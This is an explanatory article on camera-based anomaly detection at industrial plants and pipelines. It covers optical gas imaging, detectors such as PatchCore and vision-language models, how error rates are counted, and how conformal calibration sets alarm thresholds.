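# Camera-based anomaly detection at industrial plants and pipelines: how far it can be relied on and how people should verify it

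## What the cameras look for, and how their errors are counted

Camera-based anomaly detection uses cameras and image-analysis software to find problems at an industrial site, such as a cracked part, a gas leak, a fire or a machine out of line. The software gives each image, or each region of an image, an anomaly score. A higher score usually means the image looks less like the normal images the software learned from. Some systems learn from labelled examples of leaks or flames instead, but people count their errors in the same way. When the score passes a set value, called the threshold, the system raises an alarm.

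An anomaly in this sense is only a difference. A person or another instrument has to determine whether the difference matters, and how hard that is depends a good deal on what the camera is used for.

### Four uses

On a production line, a camera photographs each item as it passes, and an anomaly is an item that differs from the good ones, such as a scratched casing or a vial with a particle in it. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) reports that faulty items often make up less than 1% of mass production, and lists a Bosch production-line dataset in which 0.6% of about 1.18 million examples were faulty. The end of the line tends to have the fewest defects because earlier checks have already removed them.

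How much harm an error does there depends on the product and on what comes after the camera. A missed paint bubble annoys a customer, while missed bacteria in food can put someone in hospital. Misses matter more if the product ships straight after the camera. If a second inspection follows, it may catch them, and the plant may worry more about false alarms that scrap good parts. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) cites the 51 billion dollars that car makers paid in warranty claims in 2023 as a cost of escaped defects. That is surely too high as a measure of what cameras could save, since warranties also cover faults that no camera could have recorded. Its other example, a single contamination incident in chip-making that can cost more than 21 million dollars, is more relevant. False alarms waste material and cause downtime, and they also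 lead to what Wheat and colleagues call alarm fatigue, in which people stop trusting the system.

Fixed infrared cameras look for gas leaks. Methane is invisible to the eye but absorbs infrared radiation in a few narrow bands, so a camera with a filter for one of those bands can show a plume against its background. This is called optical gas imaging (OGI). *Optical Gas Imaging with Cooled and Uncooled Thermal Infrared Cameras*, by Jobert, Vannier and colleagues (2026), who work for a maker of infrared sensors, explains that the contrast comes from a temperature difference between the gas and the background. Without that difference, the plume does not show, however large the leak. US rules therefore set the required sensitivity for OGI cameras (19 grams of methane an hour, from two metres away) at a temperature difference of 5 °C and in near-calm wind.

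The cameras look for gas where there should be none. Compressor seals, pneumatic pumps and control vents release gas by design, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does not count that gas as a leak. On video, however, it can look the same as one.

Leaks are rare per component and mostly small. CARB's *2022 Annual Leak Detection and Repair (LDAR) Summary* (2025), from the California Air Resources Board, reports 10,082 leaks in about 8.4 million component inspections, or roughly one in 830. The mean leak released an estimated 0.019 kilograms of methane an hour. Compare that with RedLook, a fixed camera system from the company SENSIA, whose approval on 19 August 2026 appears in EPA's *Oil and Natural Gas Advanced Methane Technology Alternative Test Method* (2026). According to EPA's *Alternative Test Method (MATM-018)* (2026), the system detects a leak of 0.27 kilograms an hour 90%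 of the time. That is about 14 times the California mean. The usual reply is that a few large leaks do most of the damage, and in California about 10% of the leaks did account for 51% of the emissions. But the same figures imply an average of only about 0.1 kilograms an hour within that top tenth, still below the camera's 90% mark. (California operators survey every quarter, which probably removes many large leaks early, so sites with less frequent surveys may look different.)

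Cap-Op Energy's *Fugitive Emission Management Program FEMP Effectiveness Assessment* (2024) tracked individual leaks over five surveys and found that unrepaired leaks continued to emit but did not grow. The gas lost from a missed leak is therefore the leak rate multiplied by the time until someone next finds it. At 0.27 kilograms an hour, a leak loses about 590 kilograms over three months. Methane is also flammable, so near an ignition source the risk of fire may matter more than the lost gas. A false alarm wastes a trip by someone with a handheld instrument.

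Flame and smoke cameras look for the colour and flicker of fire or for the spread of smoke. Steam, dust, welding and low sun on metal can resemble flames or smoke, and a gas flare is a real fire that is part of normal operation. Serious fires are so rare at any one plant that its own records hardly help in estimating how often they happen. Three years without one rule out, at 95% confidence, only a rate above about one a year. A missed fire grows for minutes unless a heat detector or a passer-by catches it first. A false alarm can lead to anything from a glance at a screen to an evacuation or, where the alarm triggers a response automatically, a plant shutdown.

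The last use is patrol, in which drones and ground robots carry ordinary or thermal cameras past pumps, tanks and pipeline routes to look for problems such as an overheated bearing, a leaking flange or a digger at work above a buried pipe. Jobert and colleagues note that drones can image plumes in places that people cannot reach. A patrol camera is away from any given spot for most of the day, so it can miss an intermittent fault even if the software makes no mistakes, and if it misses a persistent fault, it cannot catch it until the next round. A false alarm means another flight or a crew sent along the route. Weather also affects detection. *Twenty-Year Review of Outdoor Air Quality in Utah, USA* (2023) describes a helicopter survey of 3,428 oil and gas facilities in early 2018 that found many plumes even though cold air made them harder to detect.

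Fixed cameras can also look for equipment faults. *Process Integrated Computer Vision for Real-Time Failure Prediction in Steel Rolling Mill* (Kurrey, Pujari and Gupta, 2025) describes a six-month deployment in a working mill that had been having about 60 stoppages a month, each lasting about 30 minutes. It reports that the system detected 92.5% of vibration anomalies and 90.7% of misalignments, and helped to prevent nearly 10 stoppages a month, or about one in six. The share of stoppages prevented can be much smaller than the detection rates suggest, because those rates refer to anomalies that experts had labelled in video frames, and a stoppage may have a cause that never appears on camera or appears too late for anyone to act.

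### Controlled and open scenes

The owner of a production line can keep the lighting, the camera distance and the position of each item constant. Most of the remaining variation then comes from the items themselves, which is what the detector is meant to measure. Even so, simple models used in pharmaceutical inspection can confuse moving bubbles with foreign particles, according to *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (2026). *Flow Mismatching* (2026), which presents a new detection method, acknowledges that accuracy on a public benchmark does not by itself establish that a detector suits a given production process.

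Outdoors, nobody controls the scene. Rain falls, shadows move, trucks park in front of valves, and snow changes the background for months. The conditions that EPA attaches to the RedLook system give an idea of how much has to go right:

- wind between 0.8 and 11 metres per second, so that the air carries the plume adequately
- no rain or snow, relative humidity of at most 95%, and air between −20 and +50 °C
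- a clear line of sight of no more than 50 metres, with the camera pointing away from direct sunlight

The camera needs a total of 15 minutes of such conditions within a screening window of at most five days. Otherwise, people survey the site with a handheld camera. Under this method, the absence of an alarm during a week of rain is therefore not evidence that the site has no leaks.

In *Assessing Emission Detection and Quantification Systems Under Varied Structural Configurations*, Cheptonui tested methane monitoring systems at a test centre and at an active site in Alberta. False-positive rates, as the trials counted them, ranged from 0.26% to 6.3% for three systems at the centre and from 1.3% to 52% for four systems in Alberta. The two groups of systems differed and not all of them used cameras, so the gap cannot be attributed to the site alone. Miss rates did not rise in the same way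 (1.7% to 18.4% at the centre, 6% to 15% in Alberta). The open site seems mainly to have added things that resemble leaks, though seven systems are too few to be sure.

### Counting the errors

Take an invented site with 20 cameras that look for gas leaks. Each camera's software makes one decision a minute: alarm or no alarm. In a little over eight hours the site produces 10,000 decisions. Suppose that a leak is in view in 20 of them, and that the counts come out like this:

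| Invented counts | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No leak | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 118 | 9,882 | 10,000 |

The 100 alarms with no leak are false alarms (false positives), and the 2 leak decisions without an alarm are misses (false negatives). The base rate, the share of all decisions that involve a leak, is 20 out of 10,000, or 0.2%. The probability of detection, the share of leak decisions that raise an alarm, is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate, the share of normal decisions that raise an alarm, is 100 out of 9,980, or 1.0%.

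Now consider the operator who receives an alarm. Of the 118 alarms, 100 are false, which is 85%. So the detector has a false-positive rate of 1% and is wrong in 85% of its alarms, and both statements are correct, because the first divides by the normal decisions and the second by the alarms. With *b* for the base rate, *d* for the probability of detection and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

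*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

which here gives about 15%. The base rate drives the result. Run the same detector in a trial where a leak is present in 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions, and it produces 1,800 correct alarms and 80 false ones. Only 4% of its alarms are then false, and nothing about the detector has changed. Satellite surveys have the same problem on a larger scale: *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) observes that, across hundreds of thousands of scenes, a 1% false-positive rate might still produce more false detections than there are true plumes.

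The "no alarm" column looks much better, with 2 leaks among 9,882 decisions, mostly because leaks are rare. A camera that never raised an alarm would still be right in 99.8% of its decisions, so overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure here.

Published figures often blur these distinctions. Ilonze, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the progress of the performance of continuous monitoring solutions*, tested nine methane monitoring systems, some with cameras and some with point sensors, by releasing gas at known rates and times. Their false-positive rate is the percentage of detection reports that were false, so it corresponds to the 85% above, not the 1%. *Assessing the Performance of Emerging and Existing Continuous Monitoring Solutions* (2025) reports rates of 7.8% to 14.0% for four of the better systems in a later trial of 13 under the same protocol. Reading a 10% rate on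 this measure as a 10% chance of an alarm in a quiet hour would be a serious mistake. Kurrey and colleagues give a "false alarm rate" of 2.8% for the steel mill, but the figure is of little use because they don't say what they divided by.

What counts as a false report also varies. In the trial by Ilonze and colleagues, one system sent 444 reports, about 47 of which counted as false under the trial's protocol. Only about 4 of those came when no gas was flowing. In the rest, the system reported a release again as if it came from a new or different source. All 47 matter to an operator who needs to know which valve to fix, but only about 4 matter to one who just wants to know whether the site is leaking.

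Lowering the detection threshold catches more leaks but also causes more false alarms, so a system can look excellent to a buyer who sees only one of its error rates. Ilonze and colleagues compare two systems from an earlier trial. One missed only 12.3% of the releases, but 82.6% of its reports were false. The other sent no false reports but missed 76% of the releases.

A probability of detection should be stated with the leak size and conditions it applies to. EPA defines a false negative as an event in which methane is present and the system does not identify a detection. That definition sets no minimum leak size, so most of the leaks in the California data would count as false negatives for the RedLook system, though they would not show that it falls short of its stated sensitivity of 0.27 kilograms an hour. Test procedure can also affect the measured probability. McManemin, Juéry and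 colleagues (2026) told participants in a French trial when each release would start and stop, and they warn in *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* that this could overstate detection.

Research papers on defect inspection mostly report another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random anomalous image scores above a random normal one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect ranking. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, points out that because the AUROC involves no threshold, it does not give the false-alarm rate at the threshold a plant selects. For example, two hypothetical detectors can both have an AUROC of 98% but differ in their false alarms. With the first, 98% of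 leak images score above every normal image and the other 2% score below them all, so it can catch 98% of leak images with no false alarms. With the second, every leak image scores above 98% of the normal images and below the remaining 2%, so it cannot catch any leak image without also flagging 2% of normal images, about 200 in the table above.

A good benchmark score or a low error rate isn't enough for an operator to decide how to respond to an alarm, or how far to trust the absence of one. Those decisions also depend on the base rate of anomalies, the alarm threshold, the size of the event and the state of the scene at that moment.

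## Choosing a detection method

The choice of method depends mostly on what images a plant can get. A factory usually has plenty of images of good items and few of bad ones, and it can't list every way a casing might be damaged. It therefore tends to use a one-class detector, which learns from normal images alone. Flames and gas plumes have a recognisable appearance, so a developer can collect examples elsewhere, label them and train a detector for each. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image, needs no training on the site's own images, although it does better with a normal image for comparison.

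### One-class detectors

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced PatchCore, a one-class detector that researchers still use as a baseline in 2026. It works like this:

1. A neural network turns the image into feature vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers that describes one small patch of the image and its immediate surroundings. The network comes ready-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. PatchCore takes the vectors from the network's middle layers, because the last layers specialise in telling ImageNet's objects apart and lose fine detail.
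2. The software does this for every normal training image and stores all the vectors in a memory.
3. It then shrinks the memory. It repeatedly picks the vector farthest from those it has already picked, until it has perhaps 1% of the total, and discards the rest.
4. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch's vector to the nearest vector in the memory. That distance is the patch's anomaly score.
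5. The highest patch score sets the score of the whole image, and a map of the patch scores shows where the difference lies.

(The published version also weights the image score by how isolated the nearest stored vector is. The example below leaves this out.)

Real vectors are much longer, but as a simple example, suppose the memory holds (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new image has two patches, (1.2, 0.1) and (3, 2). The nearest stored vector to both patches is (1, 0), at a distance of √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22 from the first and √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 from the second. The image's score is the larger distance, 2.83, so it would raise an alarm if the threshold were 1.

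The score depends on what is in the memory. If the memory also held a normal vector at (3, 2.2), say from a vent that steams once a day, the second patch would score only 0.2. If nobody photographed the vent while it was steaming, the detector may raise a false alarm every day. It is worse to include a defective item in the training images, because later items with the same defect will score close to zero. Shrinking the memory probably won't remove the bad vector, since step 3 tends to keep vectors that are unlike the others. Someone should check the training images before the software learns from them.

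The memory needs shrinking because it gets large. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* gives its size as about 200,000 vectors for a typical set of 200 to 300 training images, with 784 patches in each image. Checking a new image takes about 157 million distance calculations with the full memory and about 1.6 million with 1% of it. Roth and colleagues measured 0.6 seconds per image with the full memory and 0.17 seconds with 1% of it, at almost the same AUROC (99.1% and 99.0%). Choosing the 1% at random works less well because it can drop whole groups of rare but normal patches.

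Implementations of PatchCore can score patches differently, so a threshold that suits one may be useless in another. The memory-correction paper scores each patch by its average distance to the nine nearest stored vectors, which reduces the influence of any one odd vector. In the small example, averaging over all three stored vectors would raise the first patch's score from 0.22 to 0.98.

The 99% figures come from MVTec AD, a public set of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of product and surface. At the best threshold, PatchCore misclassified only 42 of the 1,725 test images, which is impressive for a method that trains on no defects. But this count overstates how well it would perform at a plant. Roth and colleagues chose the threshold using the correct labels for the test images, which no plant can do, and 73% of those images show a defect, a far higher share than on a production line.

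PatchCore also needs little training data. Trained on about a fifth of the images, it matched the best earlier methods trained on all of them. That probably holds only where normal items look much alike. An outdoor compressor looks different at night, in rain and in snow, and fifty pictures taken on one afternoon don't show those conditions.

Roth and colleagues acknowledge that PatchCore works only as far as the ImageNet features suit the new images. Infrared video looks little like everyday photographs, so these results may not carry over to a thermal camera. Roth and colleagues also tested PatchCore on campus surveillance video, where the anomalies were events such as fighting or cycling. Its pixel-level AUROC was 91.8%, compared with 98.1% on MVTec AD. Open scenes are harder for one-class detectors in general, because a parked truck can score as high as a real fault.

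Density methods store a statistical summary of normal images instead of examples. For each position in the image, PaDiM keeps the average feature vector and the normal spread around it. It scores a new patch by its distance from that average, relative to the spread. If the vector were just brightness, with a normal average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a value of 56 would be unremarkable, but with a standard deviation of 2 it would be three standard deviations above average. PaDiM needs items to be aligned the same way in every image so that each position always shows the same thing. PatchCore is less sensitive to alignment because it compares each patch with stored patches from everywhere in the image, but this also means it can miss a normal-looking label in the wrong place.

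Reconstruction methods train a network to reproduce normal images, or their feature vectors, and use the reproduction error as the anomaly score. A network trained only on normal images should reproduce a scratch badly. INP-Former, a recent example, condenses each image into six vectors that capture its dominant normal patterns, rebuilds every patch from them, and compares the result with the original.

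Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, confirmed the method's published AUROC of 99.7% on MVTec AD. On MVTec AD 2, a newer set with more difficult lighting and with defects at the edges of images, it averaged only 63.4%, even after they retrained it on normal images from that set. Scores ranged from 46% for wall plugs, no better than guessing, to 78% for walnuts. Small defects caused the most trouble, although they had expected large ones to, since these leave less normal material to learn from. Of the 250 MVTec AD images with the smallest defects, 36% scored below a threshold set two standard deviations above the mean score for normal images.

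In one test, a ready-trained detector mostly failed on products it was not trained on. After training on a different large dataset, it had an AUROC of 69% on MVTec AD and 51% on another dataset, VisA. Retraining about 5% of the model on normal images from each dataset raised these figures to 98% and 94%. A plant that buys a one-class detector should therefore expect to supply its own normal images.

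Image resolution can matter as much as the method. AU-PRO measures how well a detector outlines defects while flagging few normal pixels. On a hidden part of MVTec AD 2, PatchCore's AU-PRO was 28.8% with images 256 pixels wide and 41.9% at 512 pixels. INP-Former scored 34.5% at 392 pixels with its default settings. Training settings differed, so these scores are not a fair ranking of the methods. They suggest checking how many pixels the smallest important defect covers before buying a more advanced detector.

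### Detectors trained on labelled events

A labelled-event detector learns from images in which people have marked flames, smoke or plumes. In a new image, it typically picks out regions and gives each one a class, such as "flame", and a confidence score. A higher score means that the region looks more like the event, not that it looks less like normal.

This largely solves the parked-truck problem, since a truck doesn't look like a flame. But the detector can miss any form of the event that was absent from its training images. For example, a detector trained on orange flames may well miss burning hydrogen, whose flame is almost invisible in daylight. Sites also have their own lookalikes, such as steam, welding and the flare, so the training set should include local footage of these, labelled as normal.

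In their review *Anomaly Detection for Industrial Applications, Its Challenges, Solutions, and Future Directions* (2024), Alzarooni, Iqbal and colleagues note that training on labelled images can give high detection rates but works less well when one class is much rarer than the other. Semi-supervised training, which combines a few labelled images with many unlabelled ones, is a possible compromise. The review describes a chip-inspection system trained on at least 15 unlabelled images for every labelled one, which beat purely supervised models by 2% to 7% in accuracy. This approach reduces the labelling work, but someone still has to find examples of the defect.

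### Why a gas plume shows, and why it has to move

An optical gas imaging camera records infrared radiation from the background after it has passed through the gas, together with radiation from the gas itself. Jobert and colleagues derive the difference that a plume makes to the image. In simplified form it is

contrast = (1 − e^(−*αcL*)) × (*B*(*T*gas) − *B*(*T*background))

where *α* is how strongly the gas absorbs at the camera's wavelengths, *c* is its concentration, *L* is the depth of the plume along the line of sight, and *B*(*T*) is the radiation that an object at temperature *T* emits in that band. The first factor depends on the gas and approaches 1 as the plume gets thicker. The second depends only on the two temperatures. If they are equal, the contrast is zero.

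The second factor can also be negative, so gas colder than the background appears dark and hotter gas appears bright. In a single view, the same plume can appear dark against a sun-heated cover and bright against a cold wall, and it may vanish somewhere in between. A detector trained only on dark plumes could miss a bright one.

Jobert and colleagues argue that a perfect temperature match almost never happens in practice, since real backgrounds are uneven and gas from a pressurised pipe is rarely at air temperature. That seems right near the leak. Farther away, though, the gas warms or cools towards the temperature of the air, and even a modest loss of contrast is costly. They calculate the smallest amount of gas that stands out from the noise, as concentration multiplied by depth:

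| Gas-to-background difference | Cooled camera | Uncooled camera |
|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 14 ppm·m | 105 ppm·m |
| 5 °C | 31.6 ppm·m | 223.6 ppm·m |

So halving the temperature difference slightly more than doubles the amount of gas needed. A plume with 50 parts per million over a depth of two metres (100 ppm·m) would be well above the cooled camera's limit in both rows. It would be just below the uncooled camera's limit at a 10 °C difference and far below it at 5 °C.

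An uncooled camera is sometimes the better choice. Cooled cameras work at wavelengths around 3.3 micrometres, where hydrocarbons in general absorb, so they can't readily tell methane from other hydrocarbons. Uncooled cameras work at 7 to 8.75 micrometres, a range more specific to methane. The cooler in a cooled camera also wears out, typically after 27,000 hours, or about three years of continuous use. Jobert and colleagues, whose employer makes sensors for both types, suggest using either several cheap uncooled cameras at short range or one cooled camera to cover 100 to 200 metres.

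Even a plume with enough contrast can be hard to find in a single frame. In an outdoor trial, Jobert and colleagues filmed a methane release from six metres away. The release rate was about 0.8 kilograms an hour, roughly three times the rate that the RedLook system detects with 90% probability. The plume was almost invisible in a still image because the temperature differences between background objects were much larger than those caused by the gas. It became clear when they used its motion to pick it out.

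The software keeps a running average of the video as an estimate of the fixed background. Each new frame contributes 1/15 of the new average, and the old average contributes 14/15. Subtracting the average from the next frame removes whatever stays still and leaves whatever has just changed, such as the swirls of a plume. If a pixel has a steady value of 100 and gas raises it to 103, the difference is 3 in the first frame. If the gas then stays equally thick, the average rises toward 103, and after 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames a second, the difference is down to about 1.1. A steady plume therefore fades from the processed image, while a turbulent one keeps reappearing.

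Weak leaks are hard to detect for two reasons. Jobert and colleagues found that their plumes were fainter and that the swirls in them moved more slowly. The method also picks up leaves, insects and camera shake. A fixed camera needs a rigid mount, and video from a drone would need stabilising before the subtraction could work.

Jobert and colleagues designed this processing to help a person see the plume. An automatic system must also decide whether a moving region is gas. *Automated Detection of Methane Leaks* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier systems that find changed regions and then classify them. It also presents a new system for infrared images, which uses a network trained on labelled examples to draw a box around the plume and classify its leak rate. The researchers released gas at 30, 100 and 300 millilitres a minute. They measured average precision, which summarises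 how many boxes are correct and how many plumes the network finds across all thresholds, with 1 being perfect. It was 0.96 for the two smaller rates and 0.98 for the largest.

Those scores are weak evidence of how well the method would perform at a plant. Zuo and colleagues made the releases indoors at 26 °C, in front of a wall or a black body (a uniform heat source). Even if the gas was pure methane, the largest release was only about 12 grams an hour, less than a twentieth of RedLook's 0.27 kilograms. A camera could probably detect so little gas because the room had no wind, sun or clutter. Estimating the leak rate from a plume's appearance is also risky outdoors, where the same leak looks fainter as the background temperature approaches the gas temperature.

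### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer a question such as "Is anything wrong with this part?" and name the problem, which an anomaly score can't do. Researchers usually give the model a defect-free image to compare with. *InspectorGPT* (2026), for instance, tests all its general-purpose models this way.

The standard benchmark is MMAD, a set of 39,672 multiple-choice questions. *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) lists the four datasets behind it, which include MVTec AD and VisA. *AnomalyClaw* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a sample of 500 MMAD images, with one normal image for reference. The model correctly answered 95% of questions about what the object was, but only 69.95% of questions about whether it had an anomaly, where guessing would give about 50%.

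*AnomalyClaw* also presents an agent that has the model use tools to try to refute a suspected anomaly. This raised the score from 69.95% to 72.51%, but with 500 images the margin of error is about four points either way, so the gain may be partly luck. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, scored 68.63% in the same comparison. General progress in these models seems to have helped surprisingly little with this question, although models newer than GPT-5.5 may do better. A buyer should ask for the score on this question, not the average over all question types (about 76% for GPT-5.5), because easy questions about the object raise that average.

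Over 10,000 decisions at the invented site with 20 cameras, a model that is right 70% of the time on both leaks and normal scenes would catch 14 of the 20 decisions that involve leaks and raise 2,994 false alarms. That rules it out as the first detector, though it might still be useful for rechecking alarms from another system. MMAD is an imperfect guide because its images come from product inspection, not from leaks or fires. *RobustMAD* (2026) also argues that multiple-choice questions don't reflect the open-ended ones that come up in a real inspection.

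### Cracks and missing parts

Cracks, scratches and stains are structural anomalies, meaning that some part of the image looks unlike anything in the normal images. A logical anomaly breaks a rule about the scene, such as how many bolts there should be or which way a valve handle should point, and each patch of the image may still look normal on its own.

Suppose (1, 0) in the PatchCore example represents a washer and (0, 0) the bare plate under it. If the washer is missing, the image contains only patches near (0, 0), and each scores close to zero. The detector does not store the information that a washer should be there.

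*VID-AD* (Nakata, Zou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset for testing only this kind of anomaly. It has ten tabletop scenes, each with two rules. In one scene, two bolts, two washers and two nuts have to lie in the left, middle and right bins. Each scene appears under five conditions: a white background, a background of cables, a mesh background, low light and blur. This gives 50 tasks, each typically with 50 normal images for training, and 50 normal and about 110 anomalous images for testing. Each task uses the same condition for training and testing, so the results don't show what happens when conditions change after training.

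PatchCore's mean AUROC was 44.5%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. It scored only 40.4% on plain white backgrounds, so distracting backgrounds weren't the main cause. PatchCore may have scored below chance because an image with a missing part contains fewer objects, and so fewer patches that might score high by chance. CSAD, which divides the image into components and checks whether they are consistent, did best among the existing methods, at 66.2%.

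Nakata and colleagues' own method, which compares text descriptions of images, reached 83.1%. Qwen2-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model, describes each normal image in a fixed format covering properties such as counts, colours and positions. A second model learns to separate these descriptions from altered ones that contradict them. The software scores a new image by how far its description lies from the five nearest normal descriptions, much as PatchCore does with patches.

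The comparison favours the text method somewhat, because its prompts specify which properties matter in each scene and PatchCore gets no such information. But a plant could write such prompts too, so the advantage is real where the rules are known. The method also depends on accurate descriptions. For a scene with two long blue sticks and a short red one, the model got three of the five sample descriptions wrong. With a different vision-language model, LLaVA 13B, the mean AUROC fell to 70.1%. The method also can't show where a fault is. Even an AUROC of 83.1% is probably too low for an unattended alarm.

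For a single critical valve, a plant can avoid most of this difficulty by photographing the valve open and closed, in different light, and training an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures. A position switch on the valve may be even simpler.

The table below gives a starting point for common cases. Many sites will need more than one row.

| Hazard | Data available | Scene | Method to try first | Main weakness |
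|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen surface defects | Some 50 to 300 normal images, few or no defects | Fixed camera and lighting | One-class detector such as PatchCore; a density method if items are aligned | Very small defects, missing parts |
| A known, recurring defect | Many labelled examples, or a few plus many unlabelled images | Fixed camera and lighting | Labelled detector, with a one-class detector for everything else | Defects that the labels don't cover |
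| Missing or misplaced parts | Normal images and rules that someone can write down | Fixed view | Component-based or text-based method | Wrong descriptions, weak accuracy so far |
| Valve in the wrong position | Staged pictures of each position | Fixed view of the valve | Labelled classifier | Blocked view, unusual light |
| Gas leak | Labelled plume video, plus local video without leaks | Outdoors, rigidly mounted infrared camera | Motion processing with a labelled plume detector | No temperature difference, still air, steam |
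| Flame or smoke | Labelled footage from elsewhere, plus local steam, welding and flaring | Outdoors or in a large hall | Labelled detector | Unfamiliar kinds of fire, local lookalikes |
| Unlisted problems on a patrol | A few reference images | Changing viewpoint | Vision-language model with a reference image, for a person to check | Many false alarms and misses |

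## Setting the alarm threshold and estimating the false alarms

Most of these methods still need someone to set the alarm threshold. A plant can estimate in advance how many false alarms each threshold will cause, and the number is often larger than one would expect from the error rate.

This time, the invented site has a far better detector and far fewer leaks. The detector makes one decision per camera per minute, or 28,800 a day across the site's 20 cameras. Scores for normal images follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for images with a leak follow one with a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 3.09 flags 0.1% of normal images. It is 1.91 standard deviations below the mean for leak images, so the detector catches 97% of them.

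A false alarm rate of 0.1% over 28,800 decisions a day produces about 29 false alarms a day. Suppose that one real event occurs each month and is in view for a single decision. Over 30 days there are about 864 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 890 is real. A longer leak would raise more correct alarms, but they would all concern the same leak, and the operator would still have to deal with about 864 false ones.

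| Threshold (invented site) | False-positive rate | False alarms a day | False alarms a month | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 288 | 8,640 | 99.6% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 29 | 864 | 97.2% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 3 | 86 | 90.0% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 0.3 | 9 | 77.0% |

Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 removes almost 7,800 false alarms a month and lowers the detection rate by 2.4 percentage points. Raising it from 3.72 to 4.26 lowers the detection rate by 13 points but removes fewer than 80 false alarms a month.

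The AUROC is 99.98% in every row, which means that a random normal image outscores a random leak image about once in 4,900 comparisons. But each leak at this site has to be picked out from a month of normal images, 864,000 of them, and on average about 175 of those score higher than the leak. The weakest leaks account for most of that average, and a leak that scores exactly 5 would usually outscore all the normal images. The AUROC doesn't reflect the number of normal images per leak because it doesn't depend on how rare leaks are.

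Deng found a similar gap on real production defects. One detector had a mean AUROC of 97.4%, but at a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of normal images, it caught only 70.7% of small point defects. Across three runs with different normal images for training and calibration, the AUROC varied by about 0.6 percentage points, while the share of defects caught ranged from 45.5% to 87.9%.

### Setting the threshold from normal images

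A real plant doesn't know the shape of its score distribution. It could fit a bell curve, but the threshold sits far out in the tail, where a fitted curve is least reliable. Conformal calibration needs no curve. It works like this:

1. Collect *n* normal images that the detector did not learn from, and score them.
2. Choose a target false-positive rate, multiply it by *n* + 1, and round down to get a whole number *k*.
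3. Set the threshold at the *k*th highest score.

With 200 images and a target of 1%, *k* is 2 (0.01 × 201 = 2.01, rounded down), so the threshold is the second-highest score. If a new normal image resembles the 200, it is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking. It raises an alarm only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2/201, or just under 1%.

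The lowest false alarm rate that this rule can guarantee is 1/(*n* + 1), reached by setting the threshold at the highest score. For 200 images that is 0.5%, or about 143 false alarms a day at the invented site. Guaranteeing 0.1% requires 999 images, and guaranteeing one false alarm a day requires 28,799.

Even this guarantee is only an average over all the sets of 200 images the plant could have collected. The plant uses just one set for every test image, so the results for different images are not independent, as *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out. If the 200 images include no difficult scenes, the threshold will be too low every day until someone changes it. There is a one-in-20 chance that the true false-alarm rate is above about 1.5%, which would mean about 430 false alarms a day.

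Deng gives a stricter rule for plants that want more certainty. If the threshold is the highest score among *m* normal images, the chance that the true false-positive rate exceeds *α* is at most (1 − *α*)^*m*. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 299 images when *α* is 1%, 598 when it is 0.5% and 2,995 when it is 0.1%. The hypothetical site therefore needs 2,995 normal images before its operators can be 95% sure of no more than 29 false alarms a day.

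Its cameras record that many frames in two and a half hours, but frames from one dry afternoon are nearly identical, and Deng's rule requires images that are effectively independent. It is better to collect the images over weeks and to include nights, rain and unusual but harmless operations.

As with the training images, someone should check that these images really are normal. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows why unnoticed anomalies in the reference data tend to make the rule raise too few alarms. Suppose one of the 200 images at the invented site shows a leak that nobody spotted and has a score of 5. If the threshold is the highest score, it is now 5, and the detector misses half of all leaks.

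All of this assumes that future normal images resemble the calibration images, and a change of season or a dirty lens is enough to break that assumption. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, Thai and Nguyen (2026) calibrated a detector on four normal images per product, with a target false alarm rate of 20%, the lowest that four images allow. When they added noise to the test images from MVTec AD, 34.1% of the normal ones raised an alarm. On VisA, the same procedure kept the false alarm rate below the target, so the effect of a change is hard to predict.

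A vendor may offer a threshold that it calibrated elsewhere. Thai and Nguyen also examined this, using other products to set the threshold for a new one. To claim with 95% confidence that the average false-alarm rate on new products is at most 5%, a developer needs at least 59 other products, even if none of them produced a false alarm. For a rate of 20%, it needs at least 14. More images of the same products don't reduce the number of products needed. The same reasoning should apply to sites, so a million images from three plants would count as only three examples.

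A plant may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false, since operators notice that share. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains how conformal methods can control it too, but rare events require a lot of calibration data. With the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and a 10% limit, a site would need about 288,000 calibration images before a single leak among a day's 28,800 decisions could raise an alarm.

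### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

If a false alarm costs *F* and a missed event costs *M*, the expected monthly cost at the invented site is

864,000 × *f* × *F* + (1 − *d*) × *M*

where *f* is the false-positive rate and *d* is the probability of detection. Raising the threshold from 3.09 to 3.72 avoids about 778 false alarms a month, at the price of one extra missed event every 14 months or so. That is worthwhile unless a miss costs more than about 10,800 false alarms.

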